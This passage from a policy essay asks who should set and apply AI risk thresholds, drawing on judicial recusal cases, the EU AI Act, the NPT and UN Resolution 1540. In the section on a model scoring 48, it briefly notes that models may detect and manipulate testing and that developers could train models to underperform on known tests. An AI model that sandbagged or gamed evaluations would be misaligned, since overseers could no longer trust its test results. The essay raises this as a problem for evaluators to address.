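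The leading modern case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Will* (1980). In four successive years Congress had stopped or reduced pay rises for senior officials, including judges. Thirteen district judges brought two cases on behalf of their colleagues under the constitutional clause that forbids cutting a judge's pay in office. The trial court gave the first case, about two of the rises, to a new judge who had joined too late to benefit from either. It also gave him the second, although he stood to gain from at least one of the rises it covered. He ruled for the judges on all four years. The Supreme Court agreed about two of the years, because those rises had already taken effect when Congress acted, but ruled against the judges on the other two.

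The justices voted against higher pay for themselves in half of the disputed years. This is some evidence that interested judges can apply a principle fairly, but we can't tell whether the justices were generous to themselves, because no disinterested court decided the same question. The earlier income tax ruling gives less reason for confidence in judges' fairness.

Vermeule doubts that the rule is necessary. The Court said that without it some litigants would have no forum and the public would get no answer. He replies that federal judges decline to hear cases for many other reasons, and that letting judges sue in a forum biased in their favour has no obvious advantage over leaving them to pursue their claims through politics. The best defence he can find is that such lawsuits protect judges from political retaliation, which benefits everyone.

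Courts have also found substitutes when they looked for them. In 1925 all the justices of the Texas Supreme Court stood aside from a case because they belonged to the fraternal society that had brought it, and the governor appointed three women to hear it. In a Connecticut case decided in 2007, appeals judges replaced the whole supreme court. But when a California chief justice and her colleagues had to stand aside, she still chose the judges who replaced them. The leading AI powers might similarly insist on choosing the members of any neutral panel.

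Substitution also fails when everyone available has the same interest. In a Virginia lawsuit over the pay of court-appointed defence lawyers, the courts brought in a judge from another part of the country. The plaintiffs objected to him too, and he invoked necessity because all federal judges shared the institutional interest they complained of. A party may also object to everyone to escape judgment. When one litigant sued every judge on a federal appeals court, the court heard the case itself, partly to avoid giving litigants a veto over judges. An AI regime would need a similar answer for a state that accused every possible inspector of bias.

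### What an objector has to show

Vermeule offers three rules of thumb for deciding when to let people judge their own case. One is to ask how much the next precaution would add to any checks the institution already has, rather than to think about impartiality as a whole. Excluding each state's own institute from testing might add little if American and Chinese inspectors could already repeat each other's tests, but it would add a great deal if nobody else could see the results.

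The next rule is to aim for the best level of protection, not the highest. Vermeule (2013), in *The Risks of Impartiality*, calls impartiality a good "to be optimized, not maximized". He expects each extra precaution to bring smaller benefits and larger drawbacks, so pursuing a mixture of goods will usually work better than pursuing only one. He admits that this is a practical judgment he cannot prove.

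Finally, designers can leave the decision with an interested body and protect against abuse in some other way. Madison persuaded the Constitutional Convention to require a two-thirds vote for either house to expel a member, so that a bare majority could not purge its opponents. The Twenty-Seventh Amendment delays changes in Congress's pay until after the next election. An AI regime could borrow both ideas by requiring a two-thirds vote to loosen a threshold and a long delay before the change took effect. The delay would make loosening less useful to a company with a model nearly ready for release. The voting rule would need care, because requiring two-thirds to tighten a threshold would protect the states that wanted it loose.

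Penalties after the event are a weaker substitute. James Wilson told the Convention that it could trust the president with the power to pardon traitors because Congress could impeach him if he were involved in the treason. Impeachment limits the damage from a corrupt pardon, but punishing a state that had wrongly certified a model would not undo an epidemic the model had helped to cause.

On this view, anyone who objects that the leading AI powers have an interest in the outcome must also name someone else who could realistically make the decision, and show that the replacement's biases, taken together, are less harmful. States without large AI companies, for instance, have less revenue at stake, but some may want to hold back richer countries or please a powerful trading partner. The objector must also show that the change is worth any loss of expertise, independence and willingness to act,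 and that a safeguard that sacrifices less would not work as well.

The comparison can still weigh against letting the interested party judge. A state that certifies its own developers' models has a strong and obvious bias, and using an outside panel with full access to the tests might sacrifice little expertise. Vermeule's method would then lead to the same result as the maxim. Choosing a risk threshold would be harder, because dangerous models could harm every state and many states could benefit from useful ones.

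The method's weakness is that somebody has to make these comparisons, often with little evidence. Vermeule concedes that designers will have to rely on "informed guesswork". In an AI regime, the United States and China would probably do much of the guessing, and each could cite its expertise or independence as a reason to keep its own powers. A strict rule would sometimes exclude the best available decider, but it would give the two countries less room to argue for exceptions in their own favour.

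## Which tasks in an AI regime make rules and which judge cases

The view that the maxim binds only judges is useful only if people can tell making a rule from judging a case. If nobody can say whether a testing institute is applying a limit or partly setting it, the view can't settle whether the institute's government should keep out of the work. The sliding scale needs a less exact distinction, since it only has to put decisions in order. Madison distrusted interested people at either task, and Vermeule would weigh each decision separately, so an unclear distinction would matter little to their views.

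### Four tests

The American cases and statutes suggest four tests for sorting decisions.

1. Is the decision general, or is it about a named party? Denver owed a hearing to the owners along one street, but not to every property owner in the city.
2. Does it look forward to future conduct, or back to what has already happened?
3. Does it rest on legislative facts about the world, or on adjudicative facts about one party?
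4. Does it fix one party's rights or duties?

The tests usually give the same result, but not for a driving licence. The examiner decides about a named person, based on how she drove that morning, and gives her a right she lacked. Yet the licence concerns her future driving. American law classes licensing as adjudication, so a decision about future conduct is not necessarily a rule.

The table below applies the tests to seven tasks of an AI regime.

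| Task | General or named party? | Forward or back? | Kind of facts | Fixes one party's rights? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the acceptable level of risk | General | Forward | Legislative, mixed with values | No | Rule-setting |
| Translating it into capability or compute thresholds | General, unless only one developer is near the limit | Forward | Legislative | Seldom | Rule-setting |
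| Writing the test protocol | General, if written before the results | Forward | Legislative | Seldom | Rule-setting |
| Running the evaluation | Named | Back, to what the model did | Adjudicative, plus whatever the protocol leaves open | Not formally, but often in effect | Mostly adjudication |
| Certifying | Named | Both | Adjudicative | Yes | Adjudication |
| Granting an exemption | Either | Forward | Both | Yes, if for one party | Depends on its wording |
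| Imposing a penalty | Named | Back | Adjudicative | Yes | Adjudication |

Choosing a level of risk is easy to classify as making a rule, and fining a developer as judging a case. The tasks in between are harder to classify, and most of a regime's technical staff would work on those.

### Choosing the acceptable level of risk

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) drew the distinction between risk, capability and compute thresholds that this debate now relies on. They argue that whoever sets a risk threshold has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much to count the cost of reducing the risk, and how cautious to be when the estimates are poor.

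Regulators in other industries have made these trade-offs very differently. For accidents that kill a thousand people, the yearly probability they accept ranges from one in a million (British rules for transporting dangerous substances) to one in a hundred billion (Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels). Differences in cost and benefit may explain some of this gap, but some of it probably comes from differences in how much danger each authority will tolerate.

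A formula can also contain a value judgment. The Dutch nuclear regulator accepts a yearly probability of one in 100,000 for an accident that kills ten people, but only one in ten million for an accident that kills a hundred. The permitted probability falls a hundredfold when deaths rise tenfold because the regulator wants to be especially careful about large accidents. No measurement could show whether the probability should fall a hundredfold or tenfold.

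Less visible choices in setting a threshold matter as much as the number itself. Koessler and colleagues note that a threshold covering harm within 12 months would fit the business year but might miss biological weapons, which can take several years to develop. A state that wanted a lenient limit could therefore argue for a short period without changing the number.

All of this is rule-setting by every test, but the rule-maker's interests still matter. Koessler and colleagues would rather have regulators than companies define risk thresholds, because companies impose risks on other people and have worse incentives. They don't extend this reasoning to states, but a state that hosts the leading developers also imposes risks on people abroad, which counts against letting it set the thresholds alone.

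### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

Engineers can measure an AI model's computing power, but they can only estimate its yearly chance of causing an epidemic. Koessler and colleagues therefore suggest using a risk threshold mainly to work out a capability threshold. First, regulators or companies define the risk threshold. Specialists then build risk models, which trace the paths from an AI model's abilities to the harm. Finally, they identify the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the risk threshold unless the developer added safeguards.

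Suppose a regime will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 added chance each year of a man-made epidemic. Suppose also that its specialists estimate that ten groups a year would try to cause one with a model's help, and that a group with a working pathogen would succeed one time in a hundred. If the model raises each group's chance of making the pathogen by *p*, the added yearly risk is about 10 × *p* × 0.01, or 0.1*p*, so *p* can be at most 1 in 1,000. The specialists then look for the test score at which a model starts to give that much help.

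If they had estimated two groups a year instead of ten, *p* could have been as high as one in 200. The regime would then permit models that gave five times as much help, even though its members still accepted the same level of risk.

The number of groups that might misuse models is a legislative fact, and some of the best evidence about it is secret. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what models can do, while governments have the intelligence about who might misuse them. In an international regime, the estimate of that number might come from American or Chinese intelligence agencies, and other members would have no way to check it.

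This stage also involves value judgments. Specialists cannot model every path to harm, so they have to choose which to include, and Koessler and colleagues expect them to begin with a few. Each path they leave out lowers the estimated risk and loosens the resulting limit. In 2024 the companies' own thresholds tended to be too strict instead, because companies mostly considered whether an ability could cause a disaster and not how likely that was. Koessler and colleagues also think that risk estimates are too unreliable to set the limit alone. A company might find that its capability threshold allows too much risk and still keep it because the ability is very useful. The people who keep it would then be deciding how much risk is acceptable, although their job was supposedly to translate such a decision into a capability threshold.

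So the translation is rule-setting, and it is more than a technical exercise. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors to estimate separate events, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it. This would make it harder for any one assessor to bias the overall estimate.

### Standards that depend on competitors

A rule is supposed to stay the same while someone applies it, but several AI companies have written safety policies that allow it to change. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six developers considered how much risk their models added to what competitors had already released. Under such a policy, a company might weaken its safeguards because a rival had released an equally capable model with weaker ones.

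OpenAI states in its Preparedness Framework that it "may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Its conditions for doing so are that it confirm the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that the overall risk of severe harm would not rise meaningfully, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. In May 2026 OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI 2026). Meta went further in 2025 and built the comparison with other developers into the threshold. Its limits depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a particular kind of attack, so a model might fall below the limit because another company's model already enabled that attack.

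Under the four tests, an adjustment of this kind combines two decisions. OpenAI would first have to find adjudicative facts about a named rival, whose model it had not built and whose safeguards it could not fully inspect. It would then change the standard for its own future models. The rival gets no hearing, and OpenAI has an interest in both decisions because weaker safeguards save it money and time.

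Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can get the first half right. A rival may exaggerate what its model can do, and may keep some safeguards secret. Even a correct finding would not always justify the second half. The harm from bad health advice, for instance, grows with the number of users, so a second careless company adds to it. Standards could also collapse suddenly if several companies responded to one company's lapse, or slip gradually without anyone noticing.

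However, there is a serious argument for taking competitors into account. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused to add protections while the rest went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. It therefore separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and no longer promises to follow the recommendations if others do not. It has also made commitments that work in the opposite direction from OpenAI's provision, with the aim of following the stricter recommendations where it is confident that other relevant developers are doing so. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) think this separation is more honest than keeping promises a company would break, but worry that other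 developers will use it as an excuse.

States would be tempted by the same idea. A treaty might let any member that concludes another is cheating relax its own limits. The United States could then find China in breach and rewrite its own obligations, or China could do the same to the United States. Using such a clause is partly adjudication, whatever the clause is called, and even the narrowest form of the maxim would count against a state making the finding about its rival by itself.

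Using a fixed baseline avoids some of the trouble. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons depends on whether a model could help a well-funded team do work that would otherwise require one of a small number of leading specialists. The policy's example of "otherwise" is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so a rival's later release can't change the comparison.

### The European Union's two powers

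The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, the power both to make rules and to judge cases. Under the text now in force (European Commission, *Article 51*), a general-purpose model counts as posing "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", and it is presumed to have them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). The Commission must amend this threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. It can also decide that a particular model has equivalent capabilities or impact. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed many other parts of the Act in July but did not change these powers.

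Amending the number is rule-setting by all four tests, and the Commission has treated it as a question about models in general. Its science service, the Joint Research Centre, gathered international experts to study it. JRC (2025) lists six resulting reports, including one on compute thresholds.

Designating a single model counts as adjudication under at least three of the tests. The Commission decides about a named provider's product, considers facts about that product and imposes new duties on the provider. The criteria in the Act's Annex XIII, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, include the model's size and the quality or quantity of its training data. According to the European Commission, a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

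The procedure fits this sorting fairly well. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the general condition or learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is an exception because of its "specific characteristics", and the Commission rejects the argument if the evidence is too weak. A provider whose model the Commission has designated individually can ask for reconsideration after six months, but only for new reasons. Providers can therefore answer facts about their own case, as Davis thought a party should be able to do.

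The Commission can still use either power to get the same result. Suppose a company has trained a model with 8 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold, and no other model falls between 5 × 10^24 and that figure. The Commission could designate the model or lower the threshold to 5 × 10^24, and either would catch the same company on the same day. The lower threshold would also bind everyone who later trained a model of that size, but that difference would not help the company. The Commission may also amend the criteria in Annex XIII and then apply them to a single model.

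The general standard also changes without anyone amending it. The Act defines capabilities as "high-impact" if they match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models (quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*). Each better model therefore raises the standard, and a model that met it last year may not meet it now. The presumption based on computing power, however, stays the same until the Commission changes it. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that systemic risk in the Act works less as a concrete threshold than as a flexible legal category. Whoever applies such a category also decides much of what it means.

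The AI Act shows that legislators can set different procedures for making rules and judging cases even when one institution does both. It gives less support to the idea that a state with a stake in the outcome could safely keep the power to make rules and hand over the power to judge cases, because a narrow enough amendment to the rules would have the same effect as judging a case.

### A model that scores 48

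Running the evaluation is the hardest task to sort, although it looks like plain fact-finding. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, each a step in making a dangerous pathogen, and the regime treats a score of 50 or more as dangerous. A model completes 48, and the testers report a standard error of 5 points, which is about what chance produces with 100 tasks and a score near the middle. If the errors follow a bell curve and the testers had no earlier reason to expect a high or low score, the chance that the model's true score is 50 or more is roughly one in three.

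A rule that sets a limit of 50 without specifying how to treat error does not settle whether a model that scores 48, give or take 5, has crossed it. Testers who take the score at face value will find the model below the limit. Others might require the developer to show that its model is safe, so they would add the error and get 53, which is over the limit. A third group might require the regime to show that the model is dangerous, so they would subtract the error and get 43. Under the cautious approach, a model passes only if it scores below 45, and under the lenient one it fails only at 55 or above. Between those scores, the result depends on how testers treat the error. If testers insisted on being 95 per cent sure, that range would widen to about 42 to 58.

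Choosing between these approaches means weighing the risk of banning a safe model against the risk of releasing a dangerous one. Koessler and colleagues assign that trade-off to whoever sets the risk threshold. Here the testers have to make it because nobody made it earlier.

The number of attempts also changes the score, even when the model stays the same. Suppose the model always completes 40 of the 100 tasks, never completes 44, and completes each of the other 16 half the time. With one attempt at each task, it will average 48. If a task counts as completed when any attempt succeeds, two attempts will complete three-quarters of the uncertain tasks and raise the average to 52. Four attempts will raise it to 55.

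The right number of attempts depends on who is likely to misuse the model, so neither one nor four is a neutral choice. A trained chemist who can check each answer gains a lot from asking four times, but someone who cannot recognise a good answer gains little. Who is likely to misuse the model is a legislative fact, and testers have to assume something about it before they can find the adjudicative fact about the model.

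Prompts raise the same difficulty. A bare instruction might produce the 48, and asking the model to reason step by step might produce 54. Testers also have to decide how long to keep trying, since a model may have abilities they have not found a way to elicit. Anthropic's policy adds that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing, and testers would then have to judge how far to trust a low score.

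Anthropic has met these problems in real tests. In 2024 it reported that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as step-by-step prompting and taking the best of several attempts, though it thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models. It had also replaced the autonomy tasks specified in its policy with others that it considered a stronger test. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Its 2026 policy states that Anthropic cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

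A national institute that chose its own test methods could therefore clear its country's model without lying. It would allow the model one attempt at each task, give it only a bare instruction, take the score at face value and report 48. Each of those choices is defensible, but a hostile institute could also defend the opposite ones.

Testers fill gaps in the rules they apply, but so do all judges, and nobody concludes that courts are legislatures. For most models, the gap-filling would not affect the result. If a model scored 12, no reasonable choice of prompts or number of attempts would bring it to the limit of 50, so the testers would simply be applying the rule. The line between making rules and judging cases fails only when the testers' choices could move a model's score across the limit. The most capable models are the most likely to score close enough for this to happen, and they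 belong to companies in the leading AI powers.

The regime can restore much of the line between making rules and judging cases if its protocol settles the prompts, the number of attempts, the effort to spend and which side gets the benefit of error before anyone knows the results. These choices are then rules, because they are made in advance and apply to every developer. If testers make the same choices after they have seen the 48, they are deciding one company's case. But a detailed protocol also gives more power to the people who write it. On the judges-only view, an interested state may help write the protocol, so it could gain there most of the influence that the maxim bars it from having in the laboratory. Developers could also train their models to do badly on a test they knew in every detail, which is a reason to leave some details undecided or keep them secret.

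### Certificates, exemptions and penalties

If the protocol is precise, certification is little more than comparing a number with a limit. It is harder when developers have to make an argument. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry mostly require developers to make a strong case that their models are safe, but don't specify how. Someone then has to decide what counts as strong. The first certifier to accept that a model is safe because its monitoring is good shows every other developer that good monitoring may be enough. Anthropic warns that parties may disagree greatly about what good risk assessment is, and would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

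Safety regulators have worked with such standards for decades. In British nuclear regulation, a member of the public's yearly risk of death is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between the two, the operator must reduce the risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth, a principle that Koessler and colleagues trace to a 1974 statute. An inspector who applies this principle to a particular plant is judging a named party, but also deciding how much safety is worth. Someone certifying AI models under a similar principle would do both. Since the decision names a party and fixes its rights, it should still count as judging under the judges-only view.

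An exemption can either make a rule or judge a case. If a regime exempts one company's model because of how that company has secured it, the decision depends on adjudicative facts. An exemption for all models that armed forces use is general in form. But if only two states have such models, everyone will know which states the drafters had in mind, and the result will be a two-tier regime that lets some states do what it forbids others to do.

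The difference between making rules and judging cases is clearest for penalties. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information about general-purpose models, obtain access to evaluate them, order corrective measures and impose fines. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives the maximum fine as 15 million euros or 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. Legislators set that maximum for all providers, but fining one company requires someone to determine what it did. None of the four views would allow the company's own government to determine this unchecked if a neutral body could do it just as well.

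### Evidence that would settle whether the line holds

Whether evaluators apply rules or make them is partly an empirical question. The most direct experiment would give the same model and protocol to several teams, such as one American, one Chinese and one from a country without a leading developer. If all three reached the same verdict on a model near the limit, the protocol would be determining the verdict, and the evaluation would be adjudication in the ordinary sense. If the verdicts differed, and the American and Chinese teams were each more lenient toward their own country's models, the testers would be supplying part of the rule and their interests would be shaping it. A single team could also learn something useful by repeating its analysis with every reasonable choice of prompts, number of attempts and margin of error, and counting how often the verdict changed.

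A similar experiment could test the translation of risk thresholds into capability thresholds. Separate groups of specialists would each propose a capability threshold for the same risk threshold. If their proposals were close, the specialists would mostly be working out a decision already made in choosing the risk threshold. A wide spread would mean that the specialists were making much of the decision themselves, and that a regime that monitored only the choice of risk threshold would miss it.

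Outsiders could also check how many developers had a model near a given threshold when the regime adopted it. A threshold that affected only one company is hard to call a general rule. This check is easiest for compute thresholds, because computing power is relatively easy to measure and to forecast before training ends.

A rule's history is also evidence of whether its makers are making rules or judging cases. If they tend to revise a rule soon after an awkward result, usually in their own favor, they are judging cases by amending the rule. Anthropic's public record has a small example. Its policy once required new evaluations every three months, and in 2024 the company finished a set three days late. It disclosed this, judged that the lapse posed minimal risk, and extended the interval to six months, explaining that this would avoid rushed and poorer tests. The explanation is reasonable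 and the lapse was trivial. But the same company wrote the deadline, missed it, assessed the breach and changed the rule, and outsiders know this only because the company published it.

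## Rules that bind their makers less than others

Rousseau and Kant trusted people with a stake in the law to make it because they would have to live under it. But a rule that names no one can still have no effect on the people who made it.

### One ban, two drafts

Suppose states A and B have AI models trained with 5 × 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 operations. C and D have nothing so large, but each plans to train a model with 10^26. One draft treaty forbids anyone to train or run a model above 5 × 10^25 operations. A and B would have to switch off their models, and C and D would have to give up their plans. A second draft contains the same ban but exempts models trained before a date last year. A and B would keep their models, but C and D would still have to give up their plans.

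Both drafts are general in form, but unless A and B want to train new models, only the first costs them anything.

To illustrate how this affects their votes, suppose each state gains 10 from having its own model, after subtracting the danger to itself, and loses some amount from each model that another state has. The table gives the results, compared with having no treaty, for losses of 2 and 4 per model.

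| Draft | Loss from each foreign model | A and B, each | C and D, each | All four together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban for everyone | 2 | −4 | −4 | −16 |
| Ban with exemption | 2 | +4 | −8 | −8 |
| Ban for everyone | 4 | +2 | +2 | +8 |
| Ban with exemption | 4 | +8 | −6 | +4 |

Under the ban for everyone, A gives up 10 and escapes the danger from three foreign models. It will vote for the ban only if each of those models causes it a loss of more than about 3.3, so its vote is some evidence that the models are dangerous. Under the second draft, A gives up nothing and escapes the danger from C's and D's models, so it will vote yes however small the danger is. When the loss is 2, A and B each gain 4 from the second draft, but the four states together are worse off by 8.

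The exemption also changes the limit that A and B would choose. They have a reason to want a lenient limit if it binds them, but if they are exempt, they lose nothing by lowering it from 2 × 10^26, which would let C and D go ahead, to 5 × 10^25, which would stop C and D. A leading power with an exemption may therefore set a threshold that is too strict.

Removing the exemption doesn't always solve the problem. A limit of 4 × 10^26 for everyone would restrict only A, and the other three could outvote A. The Supreme Court rejected the scheme in *Carter Coal* even though the coal producers would have had to follow the hours limits they set.

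The effect of an exemption also depends on whether it covers models or states. A and B would want to train new models, which an exemption for old ones would not cover, so the ban would restrict them more as their existing models went out of date. A treaty could instead allow any state that had a model above the limit before the chosen date to go on training such models. This would create a two-tier regime, and the ban would never restrict A and B.

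### The 1967 line

The nuclear treaty of 1968 exempts nuclear-weapon states from its ban on acquiring nuclear weapons. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state in Article IX(3) as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The definition names no country, but only five meet it: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. These five are also the permanent members of the UN Security Council.

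Governments first signed the treaty on 1 July 1968, eighteen months after the cut-off date. Choosing a past date made practical sense, because a future one would have encouraged other countries to test a bomb before it arrived. If the date in the second AI draft were six months away, C and D would train their models as fast as they could. But a past date also means the drafters know exactly who will qualify.

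Most of the treaty's burdens fall on the other states. Article II forbids them to make or acquire nuclear weapons. Article III requires them to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Safeguards are the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody has diverted the material into weapons. Article III doesn't require the five to accept any safeguards.

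The five do have duties. They must not hand nuclear weapons to anyone or help a non-nuclear state make them, and like every party they may export nuclear material to such a state only under safeguards. These duties probably constrain them little, since a country with nuclear weapons seldom wants others to have them.

### The bargain with the other states

The main defence of this arrangement is that the other states agreed to it. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst (2004), in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, counted about 189 parties, more than any other arms control agreement had. India, Pakistan and Israel did not join.

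The states that joined also received promises. Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge. Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith towards ending the nuclear arms race and disarmament. Non-nuclear states gain from one another's restraint as well, because each is safer if its neighbours have no bomb.

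The invented numbers help to assess this defence. If a state loses 4 from each foreign model, C and D each lose 6 under the ban with an exemption, so they should refuse to sign unless A and B offer them at least 6 each in return. A and B could do this because each gains 8, but each would then keep only 2, exactly what it would have gained from the ban for everyone. A and B therefore gain more from the exemption than from a ban for everyone only if they give C and D less than the ban makes them lose.

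This doesn't depend on the loss being 4. Compared with a ban for everyone, the exemption lets both A and B keep their models, so A prefers it only if A gains more from its own model than it loses from B's. Compared with no ban, C gives up its own model under the exemption and avoids only the harm from D's. If all four states have the same stakes, C and D will therefore lose from an unpaid exemption whenever A and B want one. Real states have different stakes, so some might accept an exemption without payment, but the favoured side still has a motive to promise a good deal and deliver it late.

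The deadlines in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty favour the five nuclear-weapon states. Non-nuclear-weapon states that joined at the start had to begin negotiating their safeguards agreements within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, and to bring them into force within eighteen months of starting negotiations. Article VI calls for negotiations on ending the arms race "at an early date" and sets no date for disarmament.

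The other parties also gave up a chance to reopen the deal. The treaty provided for a conference after 25 years to decide whether it should continue, and in 1995 that conference extended it indefinitely. An amendment needs the votes of a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states, so any one of the five can block a change to the definition that favours it. Any other party on the IAEA's board at the time can also block an amendment. A party may withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, but its neighbours might then abandon their own restraint.

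The parties hold regular conferences to review how the treaty is working. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, reports that the May 2026 conference ended in deadlock over Iran, after single regional issues had also deadlocked those of 2015 and 2022. In November, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation*, still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, the main parts of the original bargain. The deadlock over Iran suggests that such a conference is a weak way to make the five keep their promise, though it does not prove that they have broken it.

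Consent is therefore a good reply to the complaint that the five imposed an unequal treaty on the others, but a weaker one to a state that has met its own obligations for decades and is still waiting for the five to disarm.

### Making resolution 1540

In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every country to deny support to "non-state actors" that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to outlaw their activities, and to control the materials such weapons need. Other states could not decline these duties. They had consented to them only by joining the UN, whose Charter obliges members to carry out the Council's decisions. According to Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst, this was only the second time since 1945 that the Council had used its enforcement powers to make such general law, after a resolution on terrorism that followed the attacks of September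 2001.

President George W. Bush proposed the resolution in September 2003. American and British officials discussed early drafts with each other, then brought in France, Russia and China. RFE/RL (2004) reported that the five agreed on a text in March 2004 after six months of negotiation, although Pakistan's ambassador said the negotiation took five months. The Council's ten elected members received the draft only after the five had agreed on it.

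Six countries, including Canada, Mexico and South Africa, asked for an open debate, which the Council seldom holds on a draft resolution. More than 50 countries spoke at the debate on 22 April, most of them without a vote, and the chair asked each to keep to four minutes. The first speaker, from the Philippines, said his country had no such weapons to spread but would have the same obligations as countries that did.

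India and Pakistan made their main objections in the morning session of the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004). Vijay Nambiar, India's ambassador, complained that the Council wanted both to define the rules and to monitor compliance with them, and asked, "But who will monitor the monitors?" Munir Akram of Pakistan questioned whether the Council had any right to tell states what laws to pass. He added that a body in which five nuclear-armed states hold vetoes was not the best one to oversee non-proliferation or disarmament.

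India had no seat on the Council that year. The day before the vote, Nambiar (2004) repeated his concern in *Letter dated 27 April 2004 from the Permanent Representative of India* that the Council was assuming the power to legislate and make treaties. He wrote that India would not accept outside standards that went against its national interests, or obligations from treaties it had not signed, but that it generally supported the draft.

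Pakistan did have a vote, and it used its position to get changes. Akram said the sponsors had revised the draft three times. They grouped the binding paragraphs together at Pakistan's request, and made clear that no state had to join a treaty it had stayed out of. They gave the committee that would monitor the resolution up to two years instead of six months. They also inserted the word "henceforth", which, as Akram pointed out, meant the resolution would not apply to past events. This mattered to Pakistan because, as RFE/RL reported, it had recently admitted that the father of its nuclear-weapons programme was involved in a network that sold nuclear parts to North Korea and Libya.

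That limit differs from the exemption for A and B. Lawmakers usually avoid punishing people for what they did before a rule existed, and Pakistan still had to follow the resolution from then on, but an exempt state can go on doing what the rule forbids others to do.

The Council adopted the resolution on 28 April by 15 votes to none. All ten elected members voted for it, including several that had criticised the draft. The UN's other 176 members had no vote. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst consider the effort to consult these members extensive and unusual, but note that very few changes followed the open debate and that the real negotiations took place in private.

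### Objections to authority and to interest

Most of the critics objected to the Council's authority. Algeria said that the Charter gave the Council no mandate to legislate for the world, but accepted this resolution as an exception. Indonesia and Iran took a similar view. In the afternoon session, the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting (Resumption 1)* (2004), Nepal's delegate urged the Council not to act as "a world legislature, a world administration and a world court rolled into one". These objections would apply even if no Council member had ever owned nuclear weapons.

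A few speakers objected to Council members' own interests in the matter. Cuba's delegate called it a double standard that the draft's main author had the world's largest military budget and was developing new nuclear weapons. Namibia's ambassador complained that states with weapons of mass destruction would not give them up and were preoccupied with stopping others from getting them. He considered the Council's measures unbalanced because they represented "only the views of those who drafted them". After the vote, in the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004), Akram returned to the vetoes, saying that the Council could not enforce the obligations of its five nuclear-armed members because each could block its decisions.

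Nobody cited the maxim at either meeting, nor did India in its letter. Akram came closest, but he was mainly worried about oversight and enforcement. A state that can veto action against itself is judging its own case even on the narrowest view of the maxim. Cuba and Namibia objected to interested states writing the rule, but neither demanded that the five stand aside. Like Pakistan, they wanted a larger body, such as the General Assembly or the Conference on Disarmament, where the five would still take part, which is much closer to Madison's remedy than to recusal.

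This is modest evidence that governments don't apply the maxim to rule-setting. They may have left it out for tactical reasons, since a successful argument that the Council had no power to legislate would have defeated the whole resolution. The Charter's duty to abstain was little help to them, because it covers parties to a dispute and the Council was writing a general rule. Some of the critics also had a stake in the outcome. Akram told the Council that the 1968 treaty did not "accommodate the reality that Pakistan is a nuclear-weapon State", so part of his complaint was that the treaty's 1967 cutoff excluded Pakistan.

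### How far the resolution bound the five

Britain's ambassador, Sir Emyr Jones Parry, said that the duties applied "without favour" to every UN member, including the Council's permanent members. That is true of the wording. The resolution has no cut-off date and no list of exempt states, and its third paragraph requires every country to account for and guard its weapons and materials.

The definitions in Security Council Resolution 1540 favour the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. A non-state actor is a person or body "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", so the ban on making weapons does not apply to a government's own laboratory. Another paragraph leaves all parties' rights under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty unchanged, including the special position of the five. A similar prohibition in an AI treaty might apply only to "private developers" and leave a defence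 ministry free to train any model it liked.

The resolution also required little change from some of its makers. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst point out that states such as Britain already had most of the necessary laws, while many developing countries lacked the resources to enact and enforce them. Nepal's delegate also complained about the lack of resources.

A rule-maker that already complies with its own rule has a stronger case for applying it to others than one that has exempted itself. Britain bore the cost of such laws before asking others to adopt them, which is some evidence that the cost was reasonable. If A and B already ran expensive safety tests on all their models, they could fairly make the same argument for requiring C and D to run them. The argument would be less convincing if the tests cost a fixed sum that A's companies could easily afford and C's could not.

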